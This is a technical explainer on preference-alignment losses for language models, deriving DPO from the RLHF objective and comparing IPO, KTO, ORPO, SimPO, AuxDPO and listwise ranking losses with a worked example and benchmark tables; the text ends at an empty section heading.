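# Preference alignment after DPO: listwise, multi-criteria and group-relative methods

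## From human comparisons to the DPO loss

Preference alignment is a late stage in training a language model. After pre-training on large amounts of text, a model can continue almost any passage, well or badly. Developers then adjust it towards the responses that people, or another model standing in for people, judge to be better. Until 2023 they usually did this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which they collect human judgments, train a second model to predict those judgments as a numerical reward, and then train the language model to produce responses with a high reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) that one loss function on pairs of responses can replace both training steps. Many later methods are variants of DPO.

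DPO was appealing partly because it needs only two loaded models, the language model and a frozen copy of it. RLHF usually also needs a reward model and a "critic" that estimates future reward (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, 2024). Llama 3 Instruct is among the models trained with DPO or a variant of it, according to *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of Lambert's book on RLHF. Developers were still using DPO in late 2025, for instance in Olmo 3 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3, though Lambert judges in *Lecture 6* of his RLHF course that it leads to a good model but not the best one.

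A language model assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every response $y$ to a prompt $x$. The policy, $\pi_\theta$, is this distribution for the model being trained, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is the distribution for the frozen model from which training starts.

### Why comparisons

Most preference data records which of two responses a judge preferred, rather than a score for each response. This practice has roots in earlier work on robots and games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players on human choices between two video clips, each one to two seconds long. Contractors took three to five seconds per choice on average. The researchers used 900 choices, made in less than an hour, to teach a simulated hopping robot to do backflips,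 a task for which nobody had written a reward.

The researchers asked for comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to compare consistently than to score consistently. They noticed this while running the experiments but did not measure it separately. They did test whether comparisons are also better for learning, using a computed reward in place of human ratings. On the robotics tasks, predicting comparisons worked much better than predicting scores, probably because the scale of the reward varied so much. On the Atari games, neither approach was consistently better.

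### From choices to a reward

To learn from choices, one needs an assumption about how they arise. RLHF and DPO both use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that the probability of preferring one response to another depends on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

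Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where a difference in points predicts who will win.

In an invented example, a user asks how to clear a badly blocked drain, and there are four responses. Response 1 gives complete instructions for using a strong chemical, with no warnings. Response 2 gives most of the steps and some precautions, response 3 gives the same advice more vaguely, and response 4 declines and recommends a plumber. Their helpfulness scores are (1.0, 0.6, 0.5, 0.0). If these scores are the hidden rewards, a judge of helpfulness prefers response 1 to response 4 with probability $\sigma(1.0) = 0.73$, and response 2 to response 3 with probability $\sigma(0.1) = 0.52$, which is close to chance.

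Adding the same number to all four scores would change neither probability. The Bradley–Terry model therefore determines a reward only up to a constant for each prompt, which makes DPO possible.

In RLHF, developers fit a reward model $r_\phi$ to a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of prompts $x$, each with a preferred response $y_w$ (the "winner") and a dispreferred response $y_l$ (the "loser"). They minimise the average of $-\log\sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l))$ over the dataset. This is binary classification with the reward difference as the logit.

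### The RLHF objective and its solution

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain why training a policy only to maximise reward goes wrong. The policy that maximises expected reward puts all its probability on the single best-scoring response. Even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, nobody would want a model that can produce only one text. In practice, fluency and variety decline long before training reaches that point.

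RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. For each prompt $x$ the problem becomes

$$\max_\pi\;\Big(\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)\Big)-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The sum is the expected reward, with each response's reward weighted by its probability. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The number $\beta > 0$ sets the strength of the penalty for departing from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. As Rafailov and colleagues note, the penalty also keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate.

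This problem has an exact solution, in four steps. Take a single prompt and write the penalty out, so that the quantity to maximise is the average of $r - \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses from $\pi$. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum. With the prompt left out of the notation for two lines, the problem is now

$$\min_\pi\;\sum_y \pi(y)\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}-\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

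Since $r/\beta = \log e^{r/\beta}$, the reward can move into the denominator of the fraction:

$$\min_\pi\;\sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

This would be a KL divergence if the denominator were a probability distribution, but its values do not add up to one. Their sum over all possible responses is $Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, which is known as the partition function. Dividing by $Z(x)$ gives a proper distribution,

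$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

and the objective becomes $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The term $\log Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is smallest, at zero, exactly when its two arguments are equal. The optimal policy is therefore $\pi^*$.

In words, the best policy is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. In the drain example, with helpfulness as the reward, the odds of response 1 against response 4 rise by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. That is about 2.7 at $\beta = 1$ and about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments. The formula is older than DPO and appears in other forms in other fields. Korbak and colleagues interpret it as Bayesian updating, with the reference policy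 as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof to apply the result to agents built on language models.

### The DPO loss

The solution is exact, but nobody can compute it directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. RLHF approaches it by reinforcement learning, usually with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Rafailov and colleagues instead turned the formula around. Write $\rho^*(y)$ for the ratio $\pi^*(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, the factor by which the optimal policy changes the probability of a response. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

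$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\rho^*(y)+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The troublesome $Z(x)$ is still there, but it is now a constant added to the reward of every response to the same prompt. Bradley–Terry probabilities depend only on differences between rewards, so the constant cancels:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho^*(y_1)-\beta\log\rho^*(y_2)\big).$$

The remaining expression contains only probabilities that the two language models can supply. Putting the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$ defines the implicit reward,

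$$\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\,\big(\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big),$$

and fitting it to the recorded choices by maximum likelihood, just as one would fit a reward model, gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

The implicit reward is positive if training has made a response more probable than it was under the reference policy, and negative if training has made it less probable. Rafailov and colleagues also proved that this form of reward loses no generality as long as the reference policy gives every response some probability. Every reward function then has an equivalent that differs from it only by a constant for each prompt and that some policy expresses as an implicit reward.

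DPO and RLHF have the same optimal solution if Bradley–Terry describes the judges correctly and the policy can represent $\pi^*$, but training runs with the two methods may still end at different policies. In one of the first experiments, on summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 as judge preferred DPO's output to the human-written reference summary about 61 percent of the time, against 57 percent for PPO at its best setting. Human judges preferred DPO to PPO in 58 percent of direct comparisons. The largest models in these early experiments had six billion parameters, so the results do not show how the methods compare at larger scale.

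### What one training step does

The example now needs two more sets of numbers: safety scores, and the implicit rewards of the four responses at some moment during training.

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Current implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: full instructions, no warnings | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| 2: most steps, with precautions | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 3: vaguer version of 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
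| 4: declines, recommends a plumber | 0.0 | 1.0 | −0.4 |

Suppose a judge of helpfulness preferred response 1 to response 4. The difference in implicit reward is $0.1-(-0.4)=0.5$, and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0.5)=0.474$. At the start of training, when the policy and the reference policy are identical, every pair has a loss of $\log 2 = 0.693$, so the policy has improved on this pair. If the judge also preferred response 1 to response 2, the difference is $0.1-0.3=-0.2$, which means the policy has the two in the wrong order. The loss for this pair is $-\log\sigma(-0.2)=0.798$.

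The gradient shows how training responds to such errors:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Training moves against the gradient, so the bracket on the right raises the winner's probability and lowers the loser's. The sigmoid in front weights this update, and the weight is larger the more wrongly the policy orders the pair. The weight is $\sigma(-0.5)=0.38$ for response 1 over response 4 and $\sigma(0.2)=0.55$ for response 1 over response 2. The appendix of *Direct Preference Optimization* prints this weight with winner and loser swapped; the main text has the correct form, which Lambert derives again. The weight seems to matter in practice. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a simpler loss that raised winners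 and lowered losers without it, the model's summaries degenerated into repetitions of the same word.

### Two ways to pool

The optimal policy $\pi^*$ combines the reference policy with the distribution obtained by exponentiating and normalising the reward. Statisticians who combine expert forecasts call this kind of combination a logarithmic pool. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) defines the two standard pools. A linear pool is the weighted arithmetic average of the probabilities, $\sum_i w_i\,p_i(y)$, and a logarithmic pool is the weighted geometric average, $\prod_i p_i(y)^{w_i}$, rescaled to sum to one. In $\pi^*$ the reference policy has an exponent of 1 and the reward distribution an exponent of $1/\beta$. These exponents do not sum to one, as forecasters' weights usually do, but they fit the more general form in *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015), which multiplies a prior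 by weighted powers of the opinions.

The choice of pool makes a large difference when one source gives an outcome a very low probability. In an example from *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022), two equally weighted experts give two outcomes the probabilities (0.001, 0.999) and (0.5, 0.5). The logarithmic pool is about (0.03, 0.97), and the linear pool is about (0.25, 0.75). A near-zero probability from one source can keep the pooled probability low in a logarithmic pool, while a linear pool averages it with the other source's higher probability. In alignment, a response that the reference policy almost never produces therefore stays rare unless its reward is very large compared with $\beta$.

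DPO also depends on the pool being logarithmic. In a logarithmic pool, the ratio between the probabilities of two responses involves only those two responses, so $Z(x)$ cancels. In a linear pool, the normalising constant of the reward distribution would remain in the ratio. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, find that group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores a response against others drawn for the same prompt, combines preferences by a rule other than logarithmic pooling.

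### Offline and online training

DPO doesn't require the policy to generate text during training. It is an offline method, because developers collect and label the pairs first and then train on that fixed set. PPO is online, because it keeps sampling new responses from the policy as it changes and scores them with the reward model. Ideally, the pairs for DPO come from the reference policy, but developers often reuse public datasets with responses from other models. For their dialogue experiment, Rafailov and colleagues used a dataset of 170,000 conversations from an unknown model. They first fine-tuned their own model on the preferred responses so that the reference policy would resemble the data.

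Human feedback can also be collected offline or online, whichever training algorithm is used. Christiano and colleagues tried collecting all comparisons at the start while the agent kept training with reinforcement learning, and the results were poor. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. This is evidence about outdated reward models, and it applies only partly to DPO, because a DPO policy never searches for new behaviour that such a model overrates. The policy is still limited to what its dataset covers.

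### Three meanings of "multiple preferences"

Much of the work after DPO is meant to handle "multiple preferences", which can mean several responses to one prompt, several criteria for judging a response, or several people who judge differently. The basic DPO loss takes only one winner and one loser per comparison, so it cannot represent any of these.

The DPO loss takes pairs, so a judge's ranking of all four drain responses has to be converted into pairs. In an experiment on film reviews, Rafailov and colleagues drew four responses for each of 25,000 prompts and turned each set of four into six pairs. This conversion discards the size of the preferences. On helpfulness, response 1 beats response 4 by 1.0 and response 2 beats response 3 by 0.1, but both pairs get the same kind of label. The weight in the gradient does not restore the difference, because it depends on the policy's error,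 not on how strongly the judge prefers one response. Rafailov and colleagues also derived a version of their loss for complete rankings in an appendix, but according to Lambert it has been used far less.

**Several criteria.** The loss contains one implicit reward per response, but each response in the drain example has two scores. A safety judge ranks the responses 4, 2, 3, 1 from best to worst, so the two judges disagree about responses 1 and 4. If the dataset includes both judges' labels, the total loss on that pair is lowest when the two implicit rewards are equal, which leaves the odds between the responses as they were under the reference policy. The labels cancel in this way on five of the six pairs. The judges agree only that response 2 is better than response 3, and that pair has the smallest differences in score. Response 2 has the highest combined score, but the cancelling labels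 don't raise its odds against response 1 or response 4.

Annotators often disagree. Korbak and colleagues cite agreement rates of 68 and 72 percent in two well-known RLHF projects. In the human study by Rafailov and colleagues, two people agreed on 65 percent of the comparisons between DPO's summaries and those of PPO at its best setting, and on 87 percent when one of the summaries came from a much weaker setting. The DPO loss has no variable for who made a judgment. If 70 percent of annotators prefer response 1 to response 4, the best fit for that pair is a difference in implicit reward of $\log(0.7/0.3)=0.85$. The fit would be the same if every annotator chose response 1 seven times out of ten. Developers can also settle the disagreement before training, when they turn several people's ratings into a winner and a loser. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment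 Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) compared five ways of doing so with the loss unchanged, each with its own assumption about whose judgment should count when people disagree.

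## Changes to the pairwise loss

For one pair, the DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$, where $\Delta=\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)$ is the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the dispreferred one. Researchers soon found faults in this loss and proposed many replacements. Among the best known are IPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO.

### Two faults of the DPO loss

When every label on a pair favors the same response, training can always reduce the loss by widening the gap. The loss is 0.474 at a gap of 0.5, 0.127 at a gap of 2 and 0.007 at a gap of 5, and it never reaches a minimum. Opposing labels on the same pair limit the gap, as in the earlier case where 70 percent of annotators preferred response 1 and the best gap was 0.85. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) showed in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that when the labels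 all agree, the optimal policy gives the losing response a probability of zero whatever the value of $\beta$, so the KL penalty has no effect.

Labels for a pair are often unanimous by chance. If 80 percent of people prefer one response, three randomly chosen annotators will all agree about half the time, and a dataset with a single label per pair shows no disagreement. Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF suffers less from this because reward models in practice underfit such labels, which keeps the differences in reward finite. DPO lacks that protection because it trains no reward model, although developers can stop training early.

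The preferred response can also become less probable during training. The loss depends only on the gap between the two implicit rewards, so it falls if both responses lose probability and the dispreferred one does so by a larger factor. Suppose the implicit reward of response 1 in the drain example falls from 0.1 to −0.2 and that of response 4 from −0.4 to −1.2. The gap grows from 0.5 to 1.0, and the loss drops from 0.474 to 0.313. At $\beta = 0.1$, however, response 1 now has only 5 percent of its earlier probability. The lost probability goes to other responses, which perhaps no judge has seen.

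Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, call this likelihood collapse. They cite an analysis by Feng and others, who found that the DPO loss lowers the probability of dispreferred responses faster than it raises that of preferred ones. Some fixes add a term to the DPO loss. DPO-Positive (DPOP) adds a penalty that keeps the preferred response probable, and the developers of Llama added a term that directly rewards a high probability for it. But one version of Anchored Preference Optimization deliberately lowers the probability of both responses, which makes sense if the policy already writes better responses than the preferred one in the dataset.

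### IPO: a finite target for the gap

Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimization (IPO) to stop the gap from growing without limit. They start from a more general objective than that of RLHF:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(P(y\succ y'\mid x)\big)\big]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution that produced the responses in the dataset, and $\Psi$ is any non-decreasing function. If $\Psi(q)=\log\frac{q}{1-q}$ and the Bradley–Terry model holds, the solution is the same as for RLHF and DPO. This function grows without limit as a preference approaches certainty. Raising a win probability from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.3 to the objective, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 2.2. IPO uses $\Psi(q)=q$, so the policy maximises its plain win rate, and the same two improvements add 0.009 and 0.4.

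With this choice, the optimal gap between two responses is the difference between their average win rates. If there are only two, equally common responses and one always beats the other, the win rates are 3/4 and 1/4, because each response also meets itself half the time and draws. The optimal gap is therefore 1/2. Azar and colleagues proved that the following loss on recorded choices leads to the same solution as the objective:

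$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\frac{\Delta}{\beta}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2\Big]=\frac{1}{\beta^2}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\Delta-\tfrac12\big)^2\Big].$$

The IPO loss rises on both sides of its target, so $\beta$ again controls how close the policy stays to the reference. With two responses and a uniform reference policy, the winner ends with a probability of 0.62 at $\beta=1$ and 0.99 at $\beta=0.1$, whereas DPO raises it to 1 at both values. Azar and colleagues also ran small simulations with three responses and one label per pair. DPO put all the probability on the unbeaten response at every $\beta$ they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference policy when $\beta$ was large. They left tests on language models to later work.

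IPO's main drawback is that every pair has the same target, as *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out. When each pair has one helpfulness label, the target gap is 1/2, which is too small for the pair 1 over 4 and too large for the pair 2 over 3. Repeated labels reduce this problem. If 70 percent of a pair's labels favour one response, the best gap for that pair on its own is 0.2.

The target is also relative to the reference policy. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that a policy can reach zero IPO loss and still order a pair wrongly. At $\beta=0.1$, the target multiplies the reference policy's odds of the preferred response over the rejected one by $e^5$, or about 148. If the reference policy makes response 4 more than 148 times as probable as response 1, response 4 stays more probable. IPO also does not prevent both responses from losing probability,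 because it controls only the ratio between them (*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, 2023). An online version of IPO is equivalent to Nash-MD, which treats alignment as a game between policies, according to *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024).

### KTO: single responses marked good or bad

People often react to one response at a time, for instance with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Such labels are cheaper and more plentiful than comparisons, but DPO and IPO can't use them. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed Kahneman–Tversky optimization for this kind of data. They borrowed from prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point and feel losses more strongly. *SLIME* (2026) gives the KTO loss for a single response, which in the notation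 used here is

$$\ell_{\text{KTO}}(x,y)=\begin{cases}w_D\,\big(1-\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y)-z)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is good,}\\[2pt] w_U\,\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y)-z) & \text{if } y \text{ is bad.}\end{cases}$$

The reference point $z$ is the average implicit reward of the responses the policy currently produces, which equals $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the reference policy. Training therefore pushes good responses up relative to this average and bad ones down. The weights $w_D$ and $w_U$ let developers compensate for a dataset with many more labels of one kind. The gradient is largest for responses near the reference point and shrinks with distance from it in either direction. This limits the damage from wrong labels, but KTO also learns little from a good response that the policy currently rates very low.

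Ethayarajh and colleagues split each preference pair into one good and one bad example and found that KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. KTO also matched DPO with up to 90 percent fewer good examples. The results date from early 2024 and come from models that are now old, and the researchers concluded that no loss of this kind is best in every setting.

Splitting pairs into separate good and bad labels loses information. If a judge compares all four drain responses for helpfulness, response 2 gets two good labels and one bad, and response 3 gets one good and two bad. The labels used by KTO don't record that response 2 got its bad label only because response 1 was better.

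### ORPO and SimPO: no reference policy

DPO, IPO and KTO all need the probabilities of a frozen reference policy. Developers usually create that policy in an earlier stage called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce good example responses. Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) joins the two stages and drops the reference policy. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, describe its loss as the SFT loss on the preferred response plus a weighted term that compares odds. Its usual form is

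$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[-\log p_w-\alpha\log\sigma\Big(\log\frac{p_w}{1-p_w}-\log\frac{p_l}{1-p_l}\Big)\Big].$$

Here $p_w$ and $p_l$ are the average probabilities per token of the two responses, each computed as $p=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{1/|y|}$, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the weight of the comparison.

ORPO saves a training stage and the memory for a second model. Its SFT term also helps keep the preferred response's likelihood from falling, since the term grows as that likelihood drops. But the term trains the policy to imitate the preferred response even if that response was only better than a worse one. On the pair 1 over 4, ORPO trains the model to write instructions for a strong chemical that leave out warnings.

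Simple preference optimization (SimPO) also drops the reference policy, but developers still run SFT first. Its loss, as Raheja and Pochhi give it, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\Big)\Big].$$

Dividing by length also addresses DPO's known tendency to make responses too long. The margin $\gamma>0$ is the lead that the preferred response needs before the pair's loss falls below $\log 2$. Unlike IPO's target, it does not stop the gap from growing. The loss also has no term that keeps the policy near its starting point, so developers have to rely on careful settings and short training. It's not clear that giving up the reference policy is wise, because Liu and colleagues describe a study in which DPO consistently beat two reference-free variants.

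### The losses on one pair

To compare all these losses, the drain example needs some extra numbers. Suppose response 1 has 200 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.8, and response 4 has 40 tokens with an average of −0.6. Their total log-probabilities are −160 and −24, a difference that comes mostly from length. The last column of the table shows the earlier case in which both responses lose probability and response 4 loses more. At $\beta=0.1$, the average falls to −0.815 for response 1 and −0.8 for response 4.

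| Loss | Extra inputs | Current loss | After both lose probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | none | 0.474 | 0.313 |
| IPO | $\beta=0.1$ | 0 | 25 |
| KTO (1 good, 4 bad) | $z=0.1$, both weights 1 | 0.878 | 0.789 |
| ORPO | token averages, $\alpha=0.1$ | 0.891 | 0.886 |
| SimPO | token averages, $\beta=2$, $\gamma=0.5$ | 1.241 | 0.993 |

The losses have different scales, so only changes within a row are meaningful. The current gap of 0.5 is exactly IPO's target, so training with IPO would not change it, while training with DPO would keep widening it. The SimPO loss is high because response 4 is still more probable per token than response 1. The DPO loss is lower because the probability of response 1 has risen relative to that of response 4 since training began.

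The fall in both probabilities lowers every loss except IPO's. IPO's loss rises only because the gap overshoots 1/2. If both implicit rewards had fallen by the same amount, the loss would have stayed at zero. KTO's loss on response 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.574, but the improvement on response 4 outweighs this. In ORPO, the increase in the SFT term almost cancels the decrease in the comparison term, and a smaller $\alpha$ would make the total loss rise.

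### A controlled comparison

Papers that introduce a new loss usually report that it beats DPO, but they differ in models, data and tuning. Liu and colleagues compared nine methods under a common setup on versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They ran SFT on the base models, then trained them on UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses with AI ratings. For the instruct models, which were already instruction-tuned, they generated new responses to the same prompts. The scores below are averages over six benchmarks of instruction following, reasoning and knowledge.

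| Method | Mistral base | Llama base | Mistral instruct | Llama instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 25.4 | 31.9 | 34.9 | 38.6 |
| DPO | 26.8 | 33.9 | 34.2 | 38.2 |
| IPO | 26.5 | 34.4 | 34.0 | 38.2 |
| KTO | 28.6 | 34.8 | 34.0 | 37.3 |
| ORPO | 31.6 | 34.5 | 32.6 | 37.3 |
| SimPO | 26.4 | 34.7 | 33.7 | 37.8 |

Liu and colleagues write that ORPO has the highest average on both base models, but their figures support this only for Mistral. On the Llama base model, KTO and SimPO score slightly higher than ORPO, and an older method, SLiC-HF, has the highest average, 35.1. Most of ORPO's lead on Mistral comes from one instruction-following benchmark, IFEval, where it scores 28.4 against 11.1 for DPO. Without that benchmark, ORPO would average 32.2 and KTO 31.8.

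Instruct models trained with any of the five losses in the table score lower than they did before preference training. The benchmarks mostly test for correct answers, not for which responses people prefer, so the lower scores don't show that the losses failed. The differences are also small, and the table has no error bars. The scores are mainly of historical interest, since the models date from 2023 and 2024, and they give no reason to think that any one of these losses is better in general.

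### When the policy cannot express the reward

All these losses change how the policy responds to a gap. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) argue in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (ICLR 2026) that DPO has a deeper problem, because its derivation assumes that the policy can represent any distribution over responses. A real model has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and responses, and changing one probability changes others. The model may then be unable to express an implicit reward that matches the true one, in which case statisticians call it misspecified.

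Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO then finds the closest reward that the policy can express, where "closest" depends on how often each pair appears in the data. Their example has three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so it can raise the probability of A only by lowering that of B. Training starts from equal probabilities, which give an average reward of 1.

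Suppose the dataset has 50 comparisons of A with C and only five of each other pair. The labels mostly favour A over C, and the policy can fit them only by raising A's probability. DPO ends with probabilities of 0.47 for A, 0.21 for B and 0.32 for C. The best response, B, is now the least likely, and the average reward has fallen to about 0.90. With ten comparisons of each pair, DPO raises the average reward to 1.17. But when training started from a different reference policy, the average reward fell even with equal counts.

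More labels would not help, since the proof already assumes unlimited data and perfect minimisation of the loss. RLHF with an accurate reward model cannot lower the average reward in this way, because keeping the reference policy is always an option and has no KL penalty. IPO does less damage than DPO on the unbalanced data but still ends below the starting point, at 0.97, because a finite target for the gap does not give the policy a new way to represent the reward.

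Their remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number $\delta$ for every response in the dataset and replaces the gap $\Delta$ in the DPO loss with $\Delta+\delta_w-\delta_l$. These numbers can account for the part of the reward that the policy cannot express. A penalty limits them to combinations that, to a first approximation, do not change the RLHF solution. AuxDPO discards them after training.

In tests on three models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, AuxDPO beat DPO in all twelve comparisons of how often a model gave the better response a higher probability, although IPO beat both in one. In a test of generated answers, Llama 3.1 8B was trained on UltraFeedback and then answered the multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Pro. It got 39.3 percent right after AuxDPO, 31.7 percent after IPO and 27.1 percent after DPO, compared with 25.4 percent before training. However, AuxDPO used almost three times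 as much memory as DPO on most of the GPUs.

The three-response example proves that the failure is possible, but not that it explains much of DPO's behaviour in large models. The theory is accurate only when $\beta$ is large and the policy stays close to the reference policy, whereas developers often set $\beta$ to around 0.1. The experimental gains fit the theory, but the extra variables could also help for other reasons.

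Gopalan and colleagues still assume a single true reward, and the other methods assume one criterion and one population of judges. When the safety and helpfulness judges disagree about responses 1 and 4, the best gap for the pair is zero under both IPO and DPO. With equal weights, KTO's good and bad labels on each response cancel out. SimPO's best fit gives both responses the same probability per token, and ORPO trains the policy to imitate both.

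## Learning from ranked lists and sets of responses

Some human preference data comes as ranked lists because, once annotators have read a prompt, which may be long, ranking a few more responses takes little extra work, as Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024) note in *LiPO*. Reward models reduce the work further. A developer can sample several responses to one prompt and score them all. Scoring eight responses takes eight evaluations, while comparing every pair takes 28. To build a dataset for *Ordinal Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Wang and Yin (2024) combined four existing responses to each prompt with five from a Llama 3 model, scored all nine with a reward model and kept eight.

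Developers who train with DPO on such data often keep only the best and worst responses. They can instead turn each list into pairs, as Rafailov and colleagues did with film reviews. The losses below use the whole list at once.

### Ranking as repeated choice

The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to lists. It supposes that a judge picks the best response from the full list, sets it aside, picks the best of those that remain, and continues to the end. At each step the judge picks a response with a probability proportional to $e^{r(x,y)}$. The ranking $y_1\succ y_2\succ\dots\succ y_K$ therefore has the probability

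$$P(y_1\succ\dots\succ y_K\mid x)=\prod_{k=1}^{K-1}\frac{e^{r(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{r(x,y_j)}}.$$

The product stops at $K-1$ because the last choice has only one candidate. To turn this into a loss on the policy, replace each reward with the implicit reward plus $\beta\log Z(x)$. This multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by the same factor, $Z(x)^\beta$, which cancels as it does in DPO. The negative logarithm is the listwise DPO loss:

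$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PL}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\Big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_k)-\log\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{\hat r_\theta(x,y_j)}\Big)\Big].$$

With two responses the sum has one term, which equals $\log\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y_1)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_2))$, so the loss is the ordinary DPO loss.

In the drain example, the current implicit rewards are (0.1, 0.3, 0.0, −0.4), and the helpfulness judge ranks the responses 1, 2, 3, 4. The probability of that ranking is

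$$\frac{e^{0.1}}{e^{0.1}+e^{0.3}+e^{0}+e^{-0.4}}\cdot\frac{e^{0.3}}{e^{0.3}+e^{0}+e^{-0.4}}\cdot\frac{e^{0}}{e^{0}+e^{-0.4}}=0.268\times0.447\times0.599=0.072,$$

and the loss is 2.64. Before training, all 24 possible orders were equally likely and the loss was $\log 24=3.18$. Half of the remaining loss comes from the first choice, because the policy still gives response 2 a higher implicit reward than response 1.

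Listwise DPO also behaves differently from pairwise DPO when judges disagree. Suppose the dataset contains the safety judge's ranking (4, 2, 3, 1) as often as the helpfulness ranking, so that responses 1 and 4 are each first once and last once. The best listwise fit gives responses 1 and 4 equal implicit rewards and places response 2 above them by 0.98 and response 3 above them by 0.19. Pairwise DPO on all six pairs places response 2 above them by only 0.53 and response 3 below them by 0.53. The listwise loss thus favours the compromise responses, 2 and 3, but only because a last place in this model lowers a response's implicit reward more than a first place raises it. The loss still does not account for why the rankings differ.

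### PRO: the same product with a different score

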